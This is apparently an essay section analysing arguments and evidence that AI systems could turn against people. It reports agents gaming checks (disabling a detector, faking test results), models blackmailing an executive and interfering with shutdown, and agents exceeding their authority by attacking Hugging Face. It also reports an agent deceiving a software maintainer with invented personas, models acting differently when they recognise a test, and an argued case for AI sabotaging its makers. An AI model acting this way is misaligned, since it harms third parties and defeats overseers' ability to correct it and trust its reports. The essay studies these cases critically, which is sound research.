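Bostrom's best-known support for the last premise is a comparison with gorillas. People are more intelligent than gorillas, and the fate of gorillas now depends on people. Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* replies that the comparison depicts helplessness without identifying the abilities that would cause it. Someone who fears a superintelligent machine should be able to say what it can do and how that would give it power over people who resist. This demand is reasonable because some abilities, such as hacking, might give a machine control of the electricity grid, while others, such as chess, would not.

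The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They argue that an invention changes society only after companies turn it into products and organisations adopt them, which they expect to take decades. A system would have to prove reliable in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with major ones, so they think people would usually notice a badly misaligned one while the stakes were low.

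This reassurance doesn't cover a system that behaves well in minor jobs because people are watching. Adoption can also be fast in AI development, the area that matters most here. A hospital may take ten years to hand over a task, but AI companies already use their newest models to develop the next ones. Narayanan and Kapoor present their view as a median expectation, so it is a reason to think adoption will probably be slow rather than a proof of safety.

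Pinker and Alexander argued over the same premise in autumn 2026. On 20 September, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he considers such debates a spectator sport, and set out his case there in writing. According to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the letter by IT之家, he worries about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained agents, and admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become.

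His main objection was to the idea that intelligence is a quantity which can rise from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answered in an open letter that his own case did not require so strong a claim about intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that if the trend continues, some later model will surpass people. He cited research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. He also mentioned a parody paper which "proves" that no machine can be larger than a person because size has several dimensions, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person.

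Alexander made the better case about future abilities. In 2023 Pinker wrote of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially", and the models have since passed many of the tests that sceptics set them. Pinker's point about experiments still holds, because a machine could be far more capable than a biologist and still have to wait three weeks for cells to grow. We also can't infer from a single factor in test scores how much power a given score would bring.

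By late November, Pinker and Alexander were also arguing about who keeps the machines running. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard, summarises their positions. Pinker sees AI's reliance on human-produced chips and electricity as insurance against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over power to the machines. Both could be correct. A system that depended on human workers in chip factories would have a strong reason not to kill them, but no such reason to let them make the decisions. Its dependence would therefore protect people against extinction much better than against loss of control, and that protection would end if robots learned to run the factories.

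In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander agrees that spreading a technology through the economy is very hard. He gives even odds that, once AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, it will actually be doing half of them in less than ten years. Personal computers took about twenty years to become common in the jobs where they were invaluable. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will take longer, people will have more time to notice a misaligned system, provided its faults are visible.

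### What is open to test

Instrumental convergence is mainly conceptual. The theorem of Turner and colleagues follows from its assumptions, so no experiment could overturn it, but researchers can test whether real systems meet those assumptions. Arepo, who writes as a non-expert, complains that the idea has never been defined clearly enough to yield real predictions. One remedy would be to predict how much of its task score an agent would give up to avoid shutdown. An experimenter could then offer the agent a way to avoid shutdown that lowers its score by a tenth, then by half, and record when it stops accepting. An agent that refuses at the first small loss may still have a bias towards staying on, but hardly one that would lead it to fight people.

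The premises about training are all empirical. Researchers can give a model a goal in one setting, move it to another, and see what it pursues, although a model that behaves differently when it detects a test would make the result unreliable. The premise that people stand in the way is partly true by definition, because anyone who can switch a system off is an obstacle to a system that has to stay on. How far a system would go to remove that obstacle is an empirical question. Evaluators can test parts of the claim that a system could prevail by measuring its ability to hack, persuade people and run a business, but nobody can safely test the whole claim.

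## What changes when the system can rewrite itself or build its successor?

The argument for conflict applies to any capable agent with the wrong goals, even one whose design never changes. Self-programming adds the possibility that an agent starts with good goals and loses them. One reassuring argument holds that it won't, because an agent has to judge any change to its goals by the goals it has now, and the change nearly always looks bad by that standard. Most parents would refuse a pill that made them perfectly happy and indifferent to their children, even though they would feel no regret after taking it. Because agents have this reason to keep their goals, Omohundro listed preserving them among the basic drives of intelligent systems.

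### Agents that keep their goals

The Gödel machine follows this principle strictly. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) gives it a utility function, a formula that assigns a number to the machine's situation, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. Its starting code has a problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. The proof searcher has axioms describing the hardware, the environment, the utility function and the starting code. It looks for new code and a proof that running this code now would bring higher expected utility than keeping the current code. Once it finds both, the machine runs the new code, which may replace even the proof searcher.

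If the machine leaves its code alone, it may still find a better rewrite later, so it won't take a small gain that rules out a larger one. The utility function is also code, and the machine may rewrite it only after proving that the new version is better by the standard of the old one. For example, a robot rewarded for every year it keeps fuel in its tank could replace its utility function with a faster one that led to the same choices, but not with one that rewarded watching sunsets, because it would then find less fuel.

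The drawback is that the machine must pass up every improvement it can't prove. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this, since he thinks people couldn't do much in such cases either. But people adopt unproven improvements all the time, as every company that trains a new model does.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, dropped the demand for proof and asked which agents would keep their goals if they could change themselves in any way at any time. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it values the future:

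- A hedonistic agent scores the future by whatever utility function it will have then.
- An ignorant agent uses its present function, but assumes that it will go on playing as it does now whatever it does to its code.
- A realistic agent uses its present function and foresees that it would stop trying to win.

Suppose each move earns a reward between 0 and 1, and each move counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. A steady reward of *r* per move is then worth *r* ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10*r*. Suppose also that honest play earns an average of 0.5 per move, and an agent that no longer cares about chess earns 0.1.

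| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts out choosing the best actions according to its original utility function, all its later versions will too. Bill Hibbard had proved something similar in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for an agent that changes itself only when it strictly gains. The newer proof also covers agents that pick arbitrarily between equally good options. But it assumes that the agent knows exactly what each change would do to it. It also shows only that the agent keeps its goal, so the chess agent could still tamper with the program that reports who won.

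Goal preservation is good only if the original goal was right, because a realistic agent preserves the goal as written, mistakes included. Everitt and colleagues note that if the designers got the utility function wrong and try to correct it, the agent will resist. For example, the owner of Wiener's bottle factory might try to add "but only as many as we can sell" to a goal of making as many bottles as possible. The agent would resist because, judged by its present goal, the amendment just means fewer bottles. An agent designed to learn the right goal gradually has a similar problem, because it may prefer to switch off its own learning before the goal changes any further.

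### The Löbian obstacle

Even an agent with a flawless goal runs into trouble if it insists on proof before it builds a successor. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty in 2013 and named it after the logician Martin Löb. It arises as follows:

1. An agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. It does so in a theory T, a set of axioms and rules of inference strong enough for ordinary arithmetic.
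2. The agent designs a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory.
3. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because it can't predict them all. It needs a general proof that they will be safe.
4. It can prove that the successor will act only when T proves the action safe.
5. To conclude that the action really is safe, it also has to prove, within T, that T's proofs of safety can be trusted.

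Löb's theorem blocks the last step. In the form that *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives, it concerns any statement X:

if T proves "if T proves X, then X is true", then T proves X.

Let X be "it is safe to blow up the laboratory". If T could prove that every action it proves safe is safe, it could prove that X is true if T proves X. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove X. The same argument applies to every other action, so an agent that trusted its own proofs in this way would approve of everything. If X is "0 = 1", the theorem shows that a theory which proves that all its own proofs are correct contradicts itself.

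The mathematician Nik Weaver points out in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that the agent cannot affirm the soundness of even the reasoning it uses before the change. The difficulty of approving a successor therefore does not come from the successor's greater speed or intelligence. The agent could approve a successor that used a weaker theory, since a stronger theory can sometimes prove a weaker one sound, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

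There are several partial repairs. Weaver describes two constructions from the 2013 work in which each agent in an endless series can justify switching on the next, and none falls below a set level of deductive power. A simpler option he mentions is to forbid the successor to act and use it only to prove theorems. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can reason about itself, and offers two replacements that avoid the obstacle.

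Another repair is to give up certainty. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this. It defines an agent as trusting its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self, given the chance. The paper studies agents that choose whatever they would have wanted to commit to in advance. If such an agent picks its whole plan at once, and only its outward behaviour affects the outcome, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof is short, but the agent hardly has to trust its later self, because it made every decision at the start. For an agent that decides one step at a time, the paper's first proof must also assume that the agent's decisions fit together well, an assumption the paper calls "bold and unjustifiable". It describes its results as sketches and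 says that this kind of theorem is far from giving practical advice.

The obstacle does not directly affect a language model that helps train its successor, because the model and the company choose the successor by its test results, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, without requiring a proof. But without a proof, they have no guarantee of how the successor will behave. A successor that passes 1,000 tests without a failure could still fail in up to about 0.3% of similar cases, at 95% confidence. If it takes 100,000 actions a day, that could mean up to about 300 failures a day. The tests are even weaker evidence of how it will behave in situations unlike those tested.

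### Drift over many generations

The results on goal preservation concern changes that an agent makes knowingly, but goals can also change by accident. A language model has no written list of its goals to copy into its successor, and neither the model nor its makers can yet read them reliably from its weights. Each round of training could therefore alter the goals slightly, even if everyone involved wanted to keep them.

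Small risks add up over generations. If each generation has the same probability of keeping the intended aims, whatever happened in the others, the probability that fifty in a row keep them is that number raised to the fiftieth power.

| Chance that one generation keeps the aims | Chance that all fifty do |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 |

If people catch and correct half of the failures in the 0.99 case, the chance that a generation keeps its aims rises to 0.995, and the chance over fifty generations rises to 0.78. All of these inputs are invented. Nobody has measured the chance per generation, and the result depends heavily on it. It's also unclear what counts as a generation, since a company may take months to train a new model while an agent can edit its tools several times in an hour.

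The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because successive generations share training methods, data and tests. If the 1% is instead the chance that a shared training method is faulty every time, the chance that the aims last through all fifty generations is 99%, not 61%. But later systems may be harder to check. If the chance of keeping the aims is 99% for each of the first 25 generations and 95% for each of the next 25, the chance that they last through all fifty is 22%.

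*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a fault in one generation of AI could affect the next. A coding agent might find a way around a permission check and save it as a reusable skill. If the skill earns high scores, the agent keeps it, and a later model trained on the agent's work could learn the same shortcut. Developers may also reinforce an automatic grader's blind spots if they revise it using answers it selected earlier. Gong and colleagues caution that similar faults in several descendants don't prove inheritance, because the faults may have a common cause outside the lineage.

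The fifty-generation calculation also assumes that aims, once lost, are never recovered. If a generation with the wrong aims has a 10% chance of being followed by one with the right aims, then at a failure rate of 1% the fiftieth generation has the right aims with probability 0.91. But goal preservation makes recovery less likely, because a system that judges changes by its new goals has a reason to resist returning to the old ones. Aims can also drift by degrees, and a slight drift, like the one in Thorstad's green tea example, need not be dangerous.

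### Measuring and reviewing the changes

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose catching drift early with a Goal Drift Index. It compares a model's outputs across rounds of improvement and combines four signals:

- changes in meaning, with a weight of 0.38
- changes in the statistical pattern of the outputs, with a weight of 0.29
- changes in structure and format, with a weight of 0.21
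- changes in vocabulary, with a weight of 0.12

They fitted these weights to people's judgements of whether drift had occurred. The process stops if the index passes a threshold, which was 0.44 in their experiments.

Sahoo and colleagues tried this with a small language model on 189 tasks, for up to 20 rounds each. Scores rose by 18.3% on programming, 16.8% on mathematics and 3.8% on truthfulness, and the average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.36. But on the truthfulness tasks, the model broke the rules 170 times, mostly by making things up. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how many tasks settled before the limit (27.5% and 91.5%), so its results need checking.

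A more basic problem is that the index measures a model's outputs, not its goals. A switch to bullet points will count as drift even if the model's goals haven't changed, while the score may stay close to zero if the model acquires a new goal and hides it. The index could still be an easy way to detect visible changes, but a low score is weak evidence that a model's goals are intact.

People could instead review every change, but they may not keep up. Suppose a team can read 10,000 lines of code a day and notices half of the harmful changes it reads. If the system writes 10,000 lines a day, the team catches half of the harmful changes, which gives the 0.78 in the earlier example. If the system writes 100,000 lines a day, the team reads a tenth of them and catches 5% of the harmful changes. The chance over fifty generations then falls to 0.62, hardly better than with no review. Reviewers can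 improve on this by concentrating on the riskiest code and having another AI system read the rest, though that system may miss the same problems as the one it checks. Neither method lets reviewers read a new set of weights as they would read code.

Weston and Foerster want to keep people involved at every step of the research, partly for this reason. They quote advocates of AI that learns from its own experience, who concede that it leaves "fewer opportunities for humans to intervene". Weston and Foerster think research done jointly by people and AI would be faster as well as safer. If they are right about speed, companies would have a commercial reason to do it. But Weston and Foerster also expect successful joint research to end in a superintelligent system that can improve itself. People would have had more chances to shape that system, but they would then face the same problem of review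 with a much more capable system.

### Whether an AI would want a stronger successor

A system that understood these risks might prefer not to build a successor. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a more capable AI threatens the AI that makes it for the same reasons that it threatens people. His example is a system trained to make paperclips that has come to value bending metal. It trains a better successor using the same measure of success, but the successor discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor scores higher on that measure, but it will use up the metal that the original wants to bend. The original can't copy its real goal into the successor because that goal is spread across weights that it can't interpret.

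Salib thinks that whether a system would act on this worry depends on the order in which AI systems acquire three abilities: seeing the risk, improving AI, and aligning a more capable system with their own goals. A system that could improve itself before it saw the risk would keep doing so until it noticed the danger, and one that had already learned to align its successors would have no reason to stop. Salib expects AI systems to see the risk first, then learn to improve AI, then solve alignment, because most people can follow the argument for AI risk, only a few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off once AI systems reach roughly human ability, provided the systems can influence it. Competition might lead them to continue anyway, but he suggests that AI systems could cooperate better than people do, for instance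 by showing each other their code.

The argument assumes that the system has goals about the future, but not that it wishes to survive. The metal-bending system objects to its successor because the successor will use metal for casting, and it would object even if it didn't mind being switched off. A coding agent whose only goal is to pass today's tests has no reason to object if next year's model has a different goal.

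A system that can align its successor with itself, but not with people, is a more dangerous exception. Salib replies that if alignment were easy enough for an AI to solve early, people would probably solve it too. This is a reasonable answer for retraining, but some improvements barely affect a system's goals. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved by rewriting its tools, not its model's weights. Salib considers two similar cases, exact copies and faster hardware. He argues that copies might compete, that large groups often behave in ways no member intended, and that people might notice an AI building a chip factory. None of these objections applies to an agent that writes itself a better editing tool.

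A system may build a successor even if it sees the risk that the successor won't share its goal. Suppose the system has a 10% chance of achieving its goal as it is, and a successor that shared the goal would have a 60% chance. If there is a 50% chance that the successor shares the goal, building it raises the chance of success to about 30%. In this example, the system should build the successor as long as the chance that it shares the goal is better than one in six. If people are about to replace the system anyway, it has even less to lose by doing so.

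The biggest difficulty for Salib's prediction is probably that people can order AI systems to improve AI. Today's models work on their successors because companies tell them to, and a company that noticed reluctance would probably try to train it away. Salib accepts in a footnote that people could improve AI using systems that are unaware of their own goals, and he calls this a serious danger that his argument does not cover. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic suggests that companies can speed up AI development whether or not the systems want it. The estimate doesn't refute Salib, because he predicted a plateau only if AI systems had a say.

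Such a system would have to disobey to halt AI progress. Salib imagines AI systems that stop people from building stronger ones by corrupting their data, adding bugs to their code and damaging their hardware. This sabotage might protect people from a superintelligent successor, but it would mean that a weaker system had already turned against its makers.

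## What have tests and real incidents shown so far?

Most arguments about AI systems turning on people were made before any agent was capable enough to test them. Since 2025, researchers have watched self-modifying agents for side effects and put language models into staged conflicts with people. In the summer of 2026, they also investigated real attacks that agents had carried out without orders.

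### Agents that changed themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps changes to its own code according to test scores, once produced an agent that got a perfect score by cheating. The system's language model sometimes claimed to have run a program's tests when it hadn't, and even made up the results. Zhang and colleagues set the system to fix this fault, using a detector that scored each new agent from 0 to 2 on three coding tasks. Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 honestly. Another reached 2.0 after only two changes by disabling the detector, against instructions, without fixing the fault.

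The agents cheated this way more often when they could read the detector's code. Such cheating requires no malice, and Zhang and colleagues saw no sign of any. The system favours whatever scores well, and a broken detector scored better than a real repair. High-scoring agents are also more likely to become parents, so this kind of cheat can spread. But this was one agent judged on three tasks, far too little evidence to estimate how common the problem is.

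Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for harmful behavior that self-improving agents pick up by accident. In one experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds on ordinary programming problems and saved the strategies it had learned, with no change to its weights. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Models that trained on problems they had generated themselves also became less safe. The decline was gradual in the two models that the researchers followed over 200 training steps.

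An agent that stops refusing harmful requests has lost a safeguard, but the harmful intention still comes from the person making the request. Another of their experiments is closer to misalignment. The researchers gave leading models a memory of past cases and the feedback each had received, then a new case in which the approach that had worked before would hurt someone. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still used that approach in more than 60% of cases. One medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. The researchers wrote these 40 cases by hand, so the figure measures how models respond to misleading experience, not how often they acquire it.

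A fault does less damage if a later round removes it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied when that happens. They had language models repeatedly rewrite small programs that check permissions. A typical rewrite saved time by storing the result of a check and reusing it until the user's access token changed. The rewritten program passed every test. Then they changed the rules so that a permission could lapse while the token stayed the same. The faster program went on acting without permission, while the original, which checked every time, was still correct.

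In 22 of 48 histories, the system kept selecting an unsafe program until the experiment ended, even though its archive contained a correct one. This happened because it ranked programs by scores from before the rule change. Once the researchers updated the scores, none of the 48 selected programs was unsafe on the original tests, but 3 were unsafe on a new set. The tasks were narrow, the models doing the editing never changed, and the results do not concern motive. They do improve on the fifty-generation calculation, which treated the chance of recovery as a fixed number. Here it depended mostly on the rule for updating scores, which people can change. That is encouraging for faults that a test can detect, which would not include a hidden aim.

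### Blackmail in the laboratory

In June 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in a scenario where, unlike in these experiments, a person stood in the agent's way. Each model managed email at an invented company and learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and was going to shut the model down that afternoon. In the best-known version, the company's new direction also conflicted with the goal the model had been given. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Explicit instructions not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it.

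Critics reasonably called the scenario contrived. The affair and the shutdown are both revealed in the same small batch of emails, and the model has few other ways to object, so the setup strongly encourages blackmail. Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario was artificial and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared this line of research with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers relied on anecdotes, ran too few controls and were too quick to see human traits in the apes.

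Francesca Gomez reran the blackmail scenario later in 2025 with ten models and 66,600 samples. On average, the models used blackmail 38.7% of the time. When they could refer the matter to an outside channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review, the rate fell to 1.2%. The original result is therefore repeatable, but most of the blackmail depended on the lack of such an alternative.

Shutdown tests went much the same way. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model often interfered with a program that was about to shut it down partway through a set of maths problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told the model explicitly that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing, and the interference stopped. They concluded that the model had been confused about what people wanted. Palisade later reported that, in tests using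 its own wording, some other models still interfered after being told not to. Confusion probably explains much of this behaviour, but not all of it.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it notices that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability with 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

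In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote in its reasoning whether it thought the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour, since a model might call the situation a test after deciding to behave well. Anthropic later tested this more directly by suppressing the internal activity that Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising tests, and the model misbehaved more in some tests.

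Test results can be badly misleading when a model can tell that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). Suppose a model recognises four tests out of five, misbehaves in 5% of those, and misbehaves in 50% of the situations it believes are real. It will misbehave in 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14% of tests, but in 50% of real situations if it believes they are all real. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour when a model plays along with a dramatic story that it would never meet in real use.

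Such findings also apply only to the model tested. Gong and colleagues point out that if a model acts differently when it thinks it is in training, that does not show any drift from one version to the next. But they cite evidence that models that learn to cheat on their training tasks can go on to misbehave more broadly as agents.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

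OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a secret code. The test's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and files, more than 70,000 in all. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, where they took over servers and copied private data.

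The agents had already worked out the secret codes. But they thought a grader would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had got the code by other means, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool it. OpenAI was not using such a grader, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the codes. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 cited access to the scoring system, or information about it, as a reason, and it was the main reason for about 60.

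These reasons come from the text that the models write as they work through a problem, which may not fully explain why they act. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One decided, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, calling it social engineering, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea. According to Wijk and colleagues, such concerns rarely made much difference, and none of the agents tried to alert a human.

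Some agents, including at least one with a very large budget left, gave up their own runs so that the others could learn something. A strong drive to keep running should have prevented this, but several of these agents believed they had already failed their own task and had little to lose. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that the company had trained agents to work together in certain settings, which may partly explain why they helped each other.

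The figure of 700 attackers out of 1,200 agents covers only agents that used the message board, so it is not a reliable measure of how willing such agents are to attack. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents in total, the attackers made up 3.5% of them, though most of the rest may never have had the chance to join. The 700 also read and answered one another's messages, so their attacks are closer to one large event than to 700 separate decisions.

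Wijk and colleagues' investigation was limited to six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them far too long for a person to read. They left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. They had no access to the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attackers, which OpenAI has since deactivated, as Fortune (2026) reports. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

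One of the investigators, in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. Calling it a major warning shot seems fair. Whether it will be the last depends on future systems, and the investigation provides little evidence about those.

### Ten runs in 122

On 28 July, AISI discovered an incident in its own tests, which it describes in its *Incident Report* (2026). It had been comparing two simulated networks on which models try to solve hacking challenges, and had run seven models 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

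In the worst incident, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. According to Scientific American, AISI judged this the clearest example it had seen of an AI behaving in a sustained, potentially deceptive way towards a real person without being told to deceive.

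Ten failures in 122 runs is about 8%. AISI counted both, so this figure is a frequency, unlike most percentages in this debate. But it is an average over very different models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If AISI had used Mythos 5 for all 122 runs, the same rate would have produced about 26 bad runs instead of 10. The zero in the last row is not very reassuring either, because with about nine runs per model, a model that misbehaved a quarter of the time would still have about an 8% chance of producing no bad runs.

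The 122 runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single long effort. The 95% confidence interval around the 8% would be roughly 4% to 15% if the runs were independent, but the real uncertainty is larger because they were not.

The figure also comes from a deliberately permissive test. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to measure the most the models could do. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had what they needed, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. AISI says that it can't yet tell how likely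 such behaviour would be when customers use the same models with the filters on.

The 8% measures unsanctioned action, not the probability that AI will turn on humanity. AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete the task they had been set, and none of them tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems. AISI is not sure the agent knew its victims were real, and the evidence so far is mixed. If the agent thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise, its lies are weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew were real, but they would still be dangerous because the maintainer was real.

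Other testers besides AISI have found such cases. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two independent organisations found models trying to compromise outside systems in July, sometimes successfully. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. These incidents show that the problem goes beyond an isolated episode at one company. No one can calculate a rate from them, because nobody has counted the runs in which nothing happened.

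Newer models may behave better. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and stays within its authorised scope more reliably, but this is the company's assessment of its own product. OpenAI also tightened its controls after the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune reports that it paused the training of new models for two weeks, added more monitoring of its agents and made its test environments more isolated. If such incidents become rarer, it will be hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to the models and how much to the stricter controls.

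### Which premises now have support

There is now good evidence for the first premise of the argument for conflict, that training can leave a system with aims its makers did not intend. OpenAI wanted its agents to solve hacking problems, but hundreds of them spent days trying to fool a grader. Unlike Stockfish, which seeks a win only through chess moves, the ExploitGym agents pursued their score well outside the task, using methods their instructions ruled out. Their aims could clearly also differ from what people wanted by enough to harm a third party.

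Support for instrumental convergence is weaker. In the sample of 100 attackers, 66 were interested in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials, which fits the claim that even agents with a mundane goal will gather resources. But they were taking a hacking test, where gaining access is part of the task. An agent that sought the same access while preparing a company's tax return would be much stronger evidence. Some of the attackers were also willing to end their own runs, whereas instrumental convergence predicts that agents will try to keep running.

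There is strong evidence that agents can knowingly exceed their authority and that they can coordinate. At Hugging Face they divided up the work, appointed coordinators and set rules for sharing equipment. But they also duplicated work and had conflicts, so this only partly supports Salib's suggestion that AI systems might cooperate better than people.

No test or incident has revealed a lasting aim of defeating humanity. The agents were trying to pass, or to help others pass, and there is no sign that they had any further aim involving people. But their projects could outlast them. The agent that set up the message board handed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and that second agent then directed hundreds of others. A longer-term aim could also be hidden, so the lack of evidence for one is only weak evidence that none exists.

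There is no evidence that any current system could defeat humanity either. One volunteer's refusal was enough to keep the malicious code out of the software project. At Hugging Face, the attack faded after a large group of agents, including its main coordinators, stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Those agents ran on OpenAI's systems the whole time, but OpenAI learned of the attack only about a week after it happened.

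## Why can the probability be neither counted nor calculated?

AISI could give a failure rate for its own tests because it had counted 10 failures in 122 runs. Nobody can do the same for AI turning against humanity, because it has never happened. A probability can be estimated from past cases alone, as insurers do, or from a tested model, as astronomers do, but for AI both are missing. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, attributes to two speakers the stricter view that a valid estimate needs both earlier occurrences and known mechanisms, and that any probability for AI turning against humanity is therefore meaningless. Their requirement is too strict, since either one would be enough.

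### What zero cases can show

A record without failures still puts an upper limit on the risk. Suppose every trial has the same independent chance *p* of catastrophe. The chance of getting through *n* trials unharmed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians rule out, at 95% confidence, any *p* that would have made this record less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/*n*. If 1,500 people take a new drug and none has a serious reaction, the true rate is probably below 1 in 500.

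AI research is about 70 years old. If each year is a trial, the limit is 3/70, or about 4% a year. If developers have released 1,000 models and each release is a trial, the limit is 0.3% a release. If developers release another 200 models next year, the limit for that year is about 45% by counting releases but 4% by counting years, even though both figures come from the same uneventful history.

The true risk could also be zero, since an upper limit is not an estimate. The limit is not very reassuring either, because at that level of risk people would have had only a 5% chance of getting through the past *n* trials, and would face a 95% chance of catastrophe over the next *n*. Laplace's rule of succession turns a record without failures into an estimate by adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the real cases. It gives 1/72, or 1.4%, for the next year and about 0.1% for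 the next release, but the only failure in either calculation is the imaginary one.

A more serious problem is that all these figures assume future trials will resemble past ones. For most of those 70 years, AI meant programs like Samuel's checkers player, which could not have harmed anyone. If only the last two years count, because earlier systems could do little on their own, the limit rises to 78% a year. If only systems capable of overpowering humanity count, there have been no trials and the limit is 100%. The more someone expects future AI to resemble today's, the more of the record they will accept, so the count can't settle disagreements about what future AI will be like.

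### Rival reference classes

A forecaster with no direct cases can use cases from other areas instead. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander showed that this can easily produce opposite answers. The table gives his two examples and a third that sceptics often use.

| Reference class | Record | Implied risk |
|---|---|---|
| Major inventions since agriculture | About 100, none of which killed everyone | About 0% |
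| Species with a more intelligent successor | About a dozen, all gone | About 100% |
| Predictions that humanity is about to end | All wrong so far | About 0% |

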